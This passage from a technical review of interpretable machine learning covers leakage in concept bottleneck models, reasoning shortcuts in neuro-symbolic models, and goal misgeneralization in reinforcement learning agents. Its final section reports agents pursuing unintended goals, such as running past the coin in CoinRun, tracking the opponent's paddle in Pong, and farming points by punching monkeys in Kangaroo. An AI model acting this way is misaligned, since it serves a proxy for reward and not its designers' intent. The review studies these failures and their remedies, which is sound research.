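which is +3 for one bird and −3 for the other. Converted to probabilities in the usual way, these are a 95% and a 5% chance of being a waterbird. The model is now classifying by background while reporting only wing colour. If a waterbird appears on land, its wing-colour score will be 0.71 and the model will call it a landbird, even though it has recognized the wings correctly.

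Joint training encourages a model to encode label information in its concept scores. Lowering a correct concept score from 0.74 to 0.71 adds about 0.04 to the concept loss, but if that change raises confidence in the right label from 50% to 95%, it removes about 0.64 from the label loss. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) makes the same argument with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, but a model can distinguish them by scoring "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and doing the reverse for dogs.

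Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs of leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one concept each. A label predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The joint bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50 grades, so their single score must have contained information beyond the concept. Sequential and independent bottlenecks did about as well as the predictor given the true concept.

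Sequential training doesn't always prevent leakage, though. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and the true labels couldn't help distinguish odd from even. The model's concept scores still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy, because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four", which varies with the digit's shape.

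Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck included only two of them. The best possible predictor using only the true values of those two concepts would rank a random positive example above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The joint bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time because it had encoded the missing concept in its scores for the other two.

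Rounding every score to yes or no removes the small differences. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 paper on mitigating leakage, models with soft scores were highly accurate even on datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should with unrelated concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts can reveal a lot about an image. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers can also work as a code for the species.

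### Does the background leak?

None of these experiments shows information about the background leaking. The leaked information about the digits came from their shapes, which are a valid way to tell odd from even. Leakage can let spurious features influence the predicted label, but it can let other information do so too.

On TravelingBirds, most errors seem to come from wrong concept predictions rather than leakage. The label predictor in an independent bottleneck trains on the true concepts, not the concept predictor's scores, so it can't learn to use extra information hidden in those scores. The independent bottleneck still had the same error as the joint one. Leakage may have done some harm, though, since the joint model lost the four-point lead it had over the independent one on ordinary CUB.

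*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that ordinary networks learn shortcuts too, and that treating the two problems as one can hide where a shortcut comes from. The independent bottleneck's errors support this objection, since they show that a model can be misled by the background even when its concept scores contain no leaked information.

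One way to look for a code is to combine the concept predictor from one model with the label predictor from another. If each model has developed its own code, the mixed pair will fail. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried this on CUB with full concept supervision in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), and accuracy fell by less than one point. When they gradually reduced the weight on the concept loss in a synthetic task, the original models stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but the mixed pairs fell to chance. Passing this test doesn't rule out a spurious feature, because two concept predictors trained on the same photographs could both learn to associate black wings with the same places.

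The CUB scores seem to contain more information about the species than the visible concepts provide. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained classifiers on the original annotations, which record what one person saw in each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while common bottlenecks exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, and some of the difference could come from legitimate details that the annotations miss.

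To find the source of the extra information, the audit varied how much of the image each part of the concept predictor could use. Species accuracy from the concept scores was 72% with a standard ResNet-50, 43% with patches of 33×33 pixels, and 16% with 9×9 patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and 76.2%. The photographs were cropped to a box around the bird, so much of the lost information was probably about other parts of the bird, not the background. Adding joint training to the 33×33 version raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%, much as the wing-colour example would suggest.

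### When correcting every concept isn't enough

A concept list is incomplete if it leaves out something the label depends on. A bottleneck can't reliably recognize reptiles, for example, if its list has no concept for scales. Some models make up for missing concepts with a side channel, which carries other information from the image to the label predictor.

Concept embedding models replace each concept's score with a vector, or list of numbers. For every image, the model computes one vector for the concept being present and another for it being absent, then averages the two, weighted by the estimated probability that the concept is present. The resulting vector can hold details that no concept on the list describes.

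Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured how much these details help. They trained models with all the concepts, then with a random quarter of them on CUB and a random tenth on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. MixCEM is their own model. These are the ID accuracies, in percent:

| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth |
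|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Plain joint bottleneck | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

With only a quarter of the concepts, the plain bottleneck lost more than 14 points on CUB, while the concept embedding model lost about two.

The researchers then added black and white specks to the test images and corrected the concepts one group at a time. Even after they had corrected every concept, the concept embedding model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

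It happens because a correction changes only part of what the label predictor receives. Setting "black wings" to true selects the vector for black wings being present, but the model computed that vector from the noisy image. Suppose the correct concepts add 2 points to the right species, and the side channel normally adds or subtracts up to 1 point. If noise pushes the side channel to −5, the right species ends up with −3 points and will probably lose, even with every concept corrected.

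A plain bottleneck doesn't have this problem. Each correction replaces a score with a fixed value, so once every concept has been corrected, the label predictor receives the same numbers, and has the same accuracy, whether the image was clean or noisy. This robustness is limited, since by that point a person has supplied all the concepts and the image no longer matters. If the concept list is incomplete, accuracy may also be quite low even after every correction.

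The CUB audit found further evidence that concept embedding models use information that their concept scores don't show. In models trained on the per-photograph annotations, the concept scores alone were enough to identify the species 52% of the time, but the full model was right 68% of the time. In models trained on the species-wide labels, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered that concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

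### A side channel that closes when the model is unsure

MixCEM tries to keep the side channel for familiar images and close it for unfamiliar ones. Each concept has a fixed vector for being present and another for being absent, which are the same for every image. The model adds an image-specific part to each, scaled by its confidence:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-specific part,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. If the model is 99% sure of a concept, 92% of the image-specific part gets through. At 80% only 28% does, and at 50% none does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose this rule because concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images.

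MixCEM's training also sometimes drops the image-specific parts at random, and it adds a loss for predicting the label from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. That loss prepares the model for corrections, so some of the improvement may come from it rather than from the entropy rule.

After corrections, MixCEM did much better on noisy images than the other models with side channels. Its largest advantage over the concept embedding model was about 48%, on AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts. Without corrections, the benefit was small. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% for MixCEM and from 74.4% to 24.1% for the concept embedding model.

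The entropy rule may also miss a change of background. The test images in TravelingBirds show familiar birds in familiar types of places, but in new combinations, so a model could be confident and wrong, which would leave the side channel open. When the models had all the concepts but no corrections, MixCEM did worse on the shuffled backgrounds than a probabilistic bottleneck built on fixed vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors help because they block information unrelated to the concepts. But when the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM beat another embedding model by more than ten points.

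### Three places where a bottleneck can break

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The concept predictor breaks. Noise or blur leaves the true concepts unchanged, but the model scores them differently.
- The label predictor breaks. The model correctly detects water, for example, but still treats it as evidence for a waterbird after the backgrounds have changed.
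- The concept set is incomplete. No label predictor could work on both the old and the new data, because the concepts don't contain enough information.

A change of background can cause errors in different parts of a concept bottleneck model, depending on its concept list. If the list includes "water", the label predictor can fail by relying on it. If the list has only parts of the bird, the background can still mislead the concept predictor, as it seems to have done on TravelingBirds.

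Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of bottleneck built on large pretrained image models. Nobody had annotated the concepts by hand. Two of the methods started from concepts described in words, and the third learned its concepts from the data. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary linear classifier on the same pretrained features. These are accuracies averaged over the classes, in percent:

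| Test | Linear classifier, ID | Bottlenecks, ID | Linear classifier, shifted | Bottlenecks, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.4 | 97.8–98.8 | 54.1 | 32.0–46.2 |
| MetaShift (surroundings) | 97.3 | 97.2–98.0 | 80.4 | 83.7–90.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 93.3 | 92.6–96.3 | 84.1 | 81.2–89.8 |
| Camelyon17 (other hospitals) | 92.1 | 89.1–97.0 | 93.7 | 89.7–95.0 |

A concept bottleneck doesn't by itself determine whether a model does better after a distribution shift. On Waterbirds, all three bottlenecks did slightly better than the linear classifier in distribution but clearly worse after the shift, when they did worse than random guessing between the two classes. They had apparently learned to use the background, which the shift then paired with the wrong class. On MetaShift, which also changes an object's surroundings, all three did better than the linear classifier. On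 the other two datasets, the result depended on how the researchers had built the bottleneck.

A concept bottleneck can still use spurious features if its concept list includes backgrounds. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, point out that bottlenecks that discover their own concepts also learn shortcuts, though these are easier to find because they appear as separate concepts. Deleting those concepts doesn't always fix the model. In the waterbird experiment from the first section, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* also tested removing the weights on background concepts without retraining. One model's accuracy rose by 40 points on landbirds over water but fell by 53 points on waterbirds over water, because it had relied on the background to recognize waterbirds and its remaining concepts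 weren't enough to identify them.

Choi and colleagues adapt the bottleneck to unlabelled images from the new distribution. Their method realigns the concept scores, adjusts the label predictor, and adds new concepts, with each step addressing a different kind of failure. Realigning the scores helped most with corruptions, while adjusting the label predictor produced most of the improvement when backgrounds changed.

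On Waterbirds, this adaptation raised accuracy to between 60.7% and 62.7%. But the method needs provisional labels for the new images, which it takes from two models without a bottleneck: the linear classifier and the pretrained model used without further training. The pretrained model scored 61.1%, about the same as the adapted bottlenecks. On CIFAR-10-C, the best bottleneck was more accurate than both of these models before adaptation, which reduced its accuracy from 89.8% to 85.1%. Much of the adapted bottlenecks' robustness, or lack of it, seems to come from the models without the constraint.

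### Which failures are worth accepting?

A plain concept bottleneck makes a model less likely to rely on the background when the concepts describe only the object and many classes share each one. The label predictor can't use the background directly, and the background is less useful for predicting the concepts. TravelingBirds is the best evidence for this, although the extra concept labels may account for some of the gain. The concept predictor can still fail on noisy images, just as a standard network can.

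The bottleneck introduces a different failure if the concept list omits something important. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, and that some leakage is therefore benign, because without it a model may be too inaccurate to use. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, allowing leakage raised accuracy by 18 points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections less effective under a distribution shift, and doesn't try to refute the concern about shortcuts.

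A side channel can thus restore ID accuracy, but it can also let spurious features affect predictions again, even after the concepts are corrected. The extra accuracy may well be worth that risk if the images will stay much like the training data, but a plain bottleneck with a more complete list of concepts is safer if people will be correcting concepts on noisy or unfamiliar images. A longer list only helps, however, if the model predicts each concept from the feature it names. In the CUB audit, models trained on species-wide labels often used a bird's head to predict concepts about its wings and tail.

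## Can a model use the right rules with the wrong concepts?

A concept bottleneck usually learns its concepts from labelled examples and also learns how they determine the answer. In a neuro-symbolic model, people write the rules that lead from concepts to answer, and the model normally has to learn the concepts without labels. Correct rules often leave several sensible ways to read the input, rather than the single one people hope for, so the model can get every training answer right while misidentifying what is in the picture.

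### Fixed rules, learned symbols

The standard test is MNIST-Addition, where the input is two handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. A neural network turns each image into a symbol, here a digit from 0 to 9, and a logical layer adds the two digits. The training examples are labeled with the sums but not the individual digits.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the main designs. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the symbols that lead to an answer under the rules:

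P(answer | image) = Σ P(symbols | image), summed over all symbols that give that answer.

If two images of digits have a sum of 5, the network gets full credit for reading them as 2 and 3, but also as 1 and 4 or 0 and 5. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. The Semantic Loss is a penalty that trains an ordinary network to produce symbols and answers that agree with the rules.

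DeepProbLog's answers follow the rules on any input, including OOD inputs, but the rules don't guarantee that the model reads the symbols correctly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Unlike leakage, a reasoning shortcut doesn't require hidden information in the scores, so the symbols can have the wrong meaning even when they are definite 0s and 1s.

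### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose each input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The rule is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The same network reads both images, and nobody has labelled the digits. By chance, it learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

After training, someone reuses the network with the rule "and", which gives 1 only if both digits are 1:

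| True digits | Digits as read | Exclusive-or: correct | Exclusive-or: model | And: correct | And: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every exclusive-or answer right, because the swap never changes whether the two digits match. When the rule changes to "and", the model gets (0,0) and (1,1) wrong. If the four pairs are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the images are the same and it applies the correct new rule.

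More training data wouldn't have helped, because the data already included all four pairs. A preference for simplicity wouldn't have helped either, since the two readings differ only in which name goes with which shape.

Other rules would have exposed the swap during training. Under addition, the model would read 0 + 0 as 1 + 1 and answer 2. Exclusive-or with three digits would also expose it, because (0,0,0) becomes (1,1,1) and the answer changes from 0 to 1. Marconato and colleagues' 2025 review describes a general test for models that read each image separately with the same network. A rule passes if putting the same symbol in every position gives a different answer for each symbol. Addition passes, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums. Two-digit exclusive-or fails, since (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0. If a rule passes, the model must read the symbols correctly to get all of these answers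 right, but this only helps if training includes inputs that repeat one symbol in every position.

### Counting the readings that fit

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning changes to the symbols that leave the rules satisfied. Marconato and colleagues (2023) show how to count them. Let g be the true symbols, β(g) the answer that the rules give, and α(g) the symbols that the network reads. The reading α fits if

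β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Every α that fits is a shortcut, except the intended one.

In the two-digit example, suppose the network reads both images together and can read any pair as another pair with the same answer. Each of the four pairs then has two possible readings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to read the full set that give the right answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each image separately, only the intended reading and the swap remain.

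The count therefore depends on what the network can confuse. With three digits read together, exclusive-or has 4⁸ = 65,536 readings that fit. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, consider a much narrower set of readings and count 24 that fit, which matches the six ways to order the digits times the four ways to flip an even number of them. With a single training example instead of all eight, the count rises to 192. Their program can compute these counts before a model is trained, so it can flag ambiguous tasks early.

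Real tasks can be far more ambiguous. BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person", and rules for when a car may go, stop or turn. The 2023 formula gives about 10⁹⁰³ readings that fit. This count assumes that the network can learn any reading, and it doesn't predict which ones training will find.

### How often models learn one

Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Network models until they had 30 of each that fitted the training answers almost perfectly. On three-digit exclusive-or, every model had learned a shortcut. On MNIST-Addition, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data, 83% to 100% of the models had learned one, depending on the type of model.

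These models read all the digits together. Making them read each digit separately reduced the share with a shortcut to zero on both tasks. This fix is easy to apply when the input comes in separate pieces, but a street scene doesn't come that way. The fix also doesn't prevent the two-digit swap, and it isn't enough when the training data leave out many combinations.

### When the rules or the combinations change

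Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained models on only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model with one such shortcut reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. It gets the last two sums right because it computes them as 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, but it computes the new sum 3 + 4 as 1 + 2 and answers 3 instead of 7.

All three types of model got at least 90% of the familiar sums right and almost none of the new ones. Their accuracy on individual digits hardly changed, at about 43% on familiar sums and 40% on new ones. The models misread most of the digits in both cases, but the errors cancelled out only in the familiar sums.

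A change of rules can have the same effect. Pedestrians and red lights both mean "stop", so a driving model can confuse them and still stop when it should. Marconato and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing such a model in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. It could drive on when there are people on the road. Its explanations might not reveal the problem beforehand, since "I stopped for a red light" sounds reasonable unless somebody checks it against the image.

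Bortolotti and colleagues tested this emergency rule on simulated street scenes. These are average F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections and have a maximum of 1:

| Model | Actions, original rules | Actions, emergency rules | Concepts, original rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
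| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The ordinary network was the best model under the original rules, but its performance fell the most under the new ones. This suggests that explicit rules can help even when the concepts are poor, although the ordinary network's results varied a lot between runs and it had no rules to replace. But the network using CLIP also had no explicit rules and did best under the emergency rules, so pretraining may have mattered more than logic here. The bottleneck had the best concepts, helped by about 700 examples with concept labels, but the worst action scores, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a label predictor that was too simple for the task.

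### Removing the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, whose training set contains only eight sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. Even and odd digits never appear together.

Suppose a model reads 0 as some digit t. To get the sums right, it has to read 2 as 2 + t, 4 as 4 + t, 6 as 6 − t and 8 as 8 − t. This works for t from 0 to 5. The odd digits also have six possible readings, so 36 combinations fit, and 35 of them are shortcuts. (The paper gives the total as 49, but a seventh reading of either group would need a digit below 0 or above 9.)

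One shortcut uses only three symbols. It maps 0 and 5 to 2, maps 1, 2, 6 and 7 to 4, and maps the remaining digits to 6. Without any remedy, DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network learned three-symbol shortcuts. Sorting images into three groups is presumably easier than sorting them into ten, so a preference for simplicity may well favour the shortcut.

All the models in this test read each digit separately. These are their F1 scores for the digits, in percent:

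| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

**Reconstruction** makes a second network redraw the images from the symbols and some information about handwriting style, so two different digits can no longer share a symbol. In theory, this removes 34 of the 35 shortcuts. The remaining one maps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and maps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Reconstruction can't rule out this shortcut or the swap of 0 and 1, because both keep different digits distinct. It needs no extra labels, but it did not improve digit recognition by itself, and it lowered the Logic Tensor Network's F1 score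 on the sums from 98% to 76%.

**Concept labels** for 4 and 9 should have been enough, because once a model reads those two digits correctly, the sums determine all the others. Yet two of the three types of model still scored close to zero, so training was failing to find the only solution that fit both the labels and the sums. Adding the entropy penalty, which pushes a model to use all ten symbols about equally often, mostly solved this. The penalty also needs no labels, but it assumes that the concepts are about equally common.

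No combination of remedies got the Semantic Loss models above 62% on the digits, though they scored over 99% on the sums. They use a separate neural layer to predict the sum, which probably lets them get it right whatever digits they predict. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) also finds that how the rules connect to the network matters a great deal.

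Concepts in real images take more work to label. BDD-OIA has about 16,000 training images, each with 21 concepts to label. Training DeepProbLog on these labels raised its concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its action score from 71.4% to 68.2%, so choosing between the two models by action score alone would have favored the one with worse concepts.

Adding a second task worked best in the experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained models on three pairs of digits, (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3). Every type of model had a digit score of zero when trained on sums alone. The scores were 38% to 78% with products alone and at least 98% with both. One shortcut for the sums reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, but it makes the product of 1 and 3 equal 0 instead of 3. The products alone don't determine how a model reads 2, because 2 only appears with 0. Only the intended reading of the digits gives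 both the right sums and the right products.

In the exclusive-or example, also training the model on "and" would rule out the swap. This needs no concept labels, but somebody has to find a second question about the same concepts, write its rules and collect its answers. The second question also has to break the symmetry, which asking whether the two digits match would not do, because its answer is always the opposite of exclusive-or.

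### Exposing a shortcut without removing it

If the data doesn't favour one reading of the symbols over another, the model should at least be uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for every reading that fits the data equally well. Most neuro-symbolic models can't represent this because they treat the symbols as independent. For example, if a model independently gives each digit in the pair (0,0) a 50% chance of being 1, the exclusive-or comes out as 1 half the time. The correct answer is 0, so the model has to commit to one reading to answer correctly.

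An ensemble, or group of models, avoids this. Suppose one model has the intended reading and another has the swap. For the images (0,0), their average gives (0,0) and (1,1) a 50% chance each. Both pairs have an exclusive-or of 0, so that answer is still certain. Under "and", the average gives 0 and 1 a 50% chance each, so the user can tell that the answer is unreliable but not which answer is right.

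BEARS (Marconato and colleagues, 2024) trains such an ensemble one model at a time. Each new model has to fit the answers, and training also rewards it for reading the symbols differently from earlier models. The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and accuracy. On the new sums in the four-sum experiment, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's error from 87 to 38 points for the digits and from 92 to 39 for the sums. For the Semantic Loss, the error on the sums fell only from 95 to 75, so those models were still often confidently wrong.

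The ensembles had five models for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. The fifth model took nearly seven times as long per training step as a DeepProbLog model trained alone. The reward for disagreement also needs careful tuning. If it is too weak, the models tend to learn the same shortcut and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single model. If it is too strong, the models may fit the answers less well.

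Knowing where a model is uncertain can reduce the number of concept labels needed. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers started with labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects whose shape and colour were most uncertain. When they used BEARS to estimate uncertainty, 50 more labels brought concept accuracy above 90%. When they used DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than choosing objects at random.

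## Do interpretable agents avoid learning the wrong goal?

The neuro-symbolic models in the previous section misinterpreted their inputs. An agent can also interpret its inputs correctly but pursue the wrong goal. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something its designers didn't intend.

### The coin at the end of the level

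The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

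In training, running to the right and getting the coin earned the same reward on every level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and that agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

An agent with the wrong goal can still get a fairly good score. In another replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent got the displaced coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. It did not seek out the coin, and may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding hazards.

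Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two probabilities for the agent's path τ through a new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary fixed rule, averaged over many rules. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, p_agt(τ) was millions of times larger than p_dev(τ) for a path to the goal's old location, but smaller than p_dev(τ) for the path of an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

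Reading part of an agent can also give the wrong idea of its goal. These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so someone who had studied only the critic would have expected the agent to stop there, but it kept going in all 114 cases.

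### Objects, distances and a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built readable agents for nine Atari games. The agents choose an action in three steps:

- An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. In the main experiments it took these from the game's memory, so it made almost no errors.
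- Functions written by people calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
- A decision tree compares these values with thresholds and selects an action. In Skiing, for example, one branch steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same concepts, then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree can only make the network's policy readable, so if the network has learned the wrong goal, a faithful tree will have it too. While the network is learning, the main constraint is that it receives named objects and relations instead of pixels.

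These agents did about as well as, or better than, ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels. Removing the relations made the trees worse at six of the nine games but the networks worse at only one, because a network can compute a distance from two positions by itself.

### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore return the ball by keeping its paddle level with the opponent's.

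The readable agent's tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The readable agent and the deep agent both fell to about the level of random play, from averages of 17.2 and 16.4 in the ordinary game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

Heat maps had not revealed the problem with the deep agents. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as you would expect from an agent that watches the ball and aims away from its opponent. They would look much the same for an agent that uses the opponent to locate the ball, because a heat map shows which objects matter but not how the agent uses them. The tree does show how the agent uses them, because it contains the actual comparison.

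The theory of description length from earlier suggests why the constraint didn't prevent the shortcut. In this vocabulary, "stay level with the ball" and "stay level with the opponent" each compare one vertical distance with a threshold. They are equally short, so a preference for short rules doesn't favor either. The ball also flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues think may have made the opponent the more reliable guide.

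They fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects and training again. The new agent scored 17.5 on average in the ordinary game and could also play with the opponent hidden. They also removed some other concepts, such as colours, but removing only those would not have stopped the agent from following the opponent's paddle.

A person made this fix, and it doesn't require a readable agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found deep agents play just as well when they train on the altered versions of Pong. Painting over the opponent's paddle during training would probably have helped the deep agent too. The tree helped by showing the researchers what to remove, and the list of named objects made it easy to remove.

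### Punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but the game gives more points for punching monkeys. Without human guidance, the readable agents averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, but they did not complete the level.

The agents pursued the reward they were given, which didn't match what the game's designers wanted. This isn't goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' sense, because nothing changed between training and testing. We shouldn't expect any constraint on the policy's form to fix this mismatch, because even a perfectly readable agent would presumably punch monkeys if it maximized the score.

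Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for climbing and for moving left or right depending on the floor, which more or less describes the route to the joey. The guided agents completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points. The deep agents did not get the extra reward, so the experiment shows that the reward helped, but not that a readable agent makes better use of it than a deep one.

Human guidance can also introduce a new wrong goal. In Skiing, where the player must pass between pairs of flags, the researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers added a reward for speed, which got it moving again. The problem was obvious from watching the game, without reading a decision tree.

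### Hiding the background instead

An agent may not need symbols to avoid the Pong shortcut. Blüml and colleagues gave image networks simplified pictures in which everything except the objects was blank. They compared several versions of these pictures with ordinary pixels and with a list of object properties. These are the average Pong scores, where "lazy" means that the opponent stands still while the ball is coming towards the agent:

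| Input | Ordinary game | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects with their original appearance | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate picture for each type of object | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

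Of these inputs, the list of properties is closest to what the readable agents received, and the networks given it did worst. The simplified pictures still showed the opponent, so the networks could have learned to follow it, but they mostly didn't. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image networks favour nearby features, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. There were only three training runs per input, and some of the lazy-opponent scores varied widely, with an interval from −2 to 20 for the white boxes.

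These agents are ordinary image networks given simplified pictures, so their policies are no easier to read. This kind of input restriction helped in Pong, but hiding the background caused a new failure in Riverraid, where the player flies a jet along a river. The simplified pictures left out the river, and the agents apparently learned its course by playing, since they scored as well as the pixel agent on the original game. When the researchers straightened the river, the pixel agent kept 85% of its score, while the others kept 33% to 37%.

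### Easier versions of familiar games

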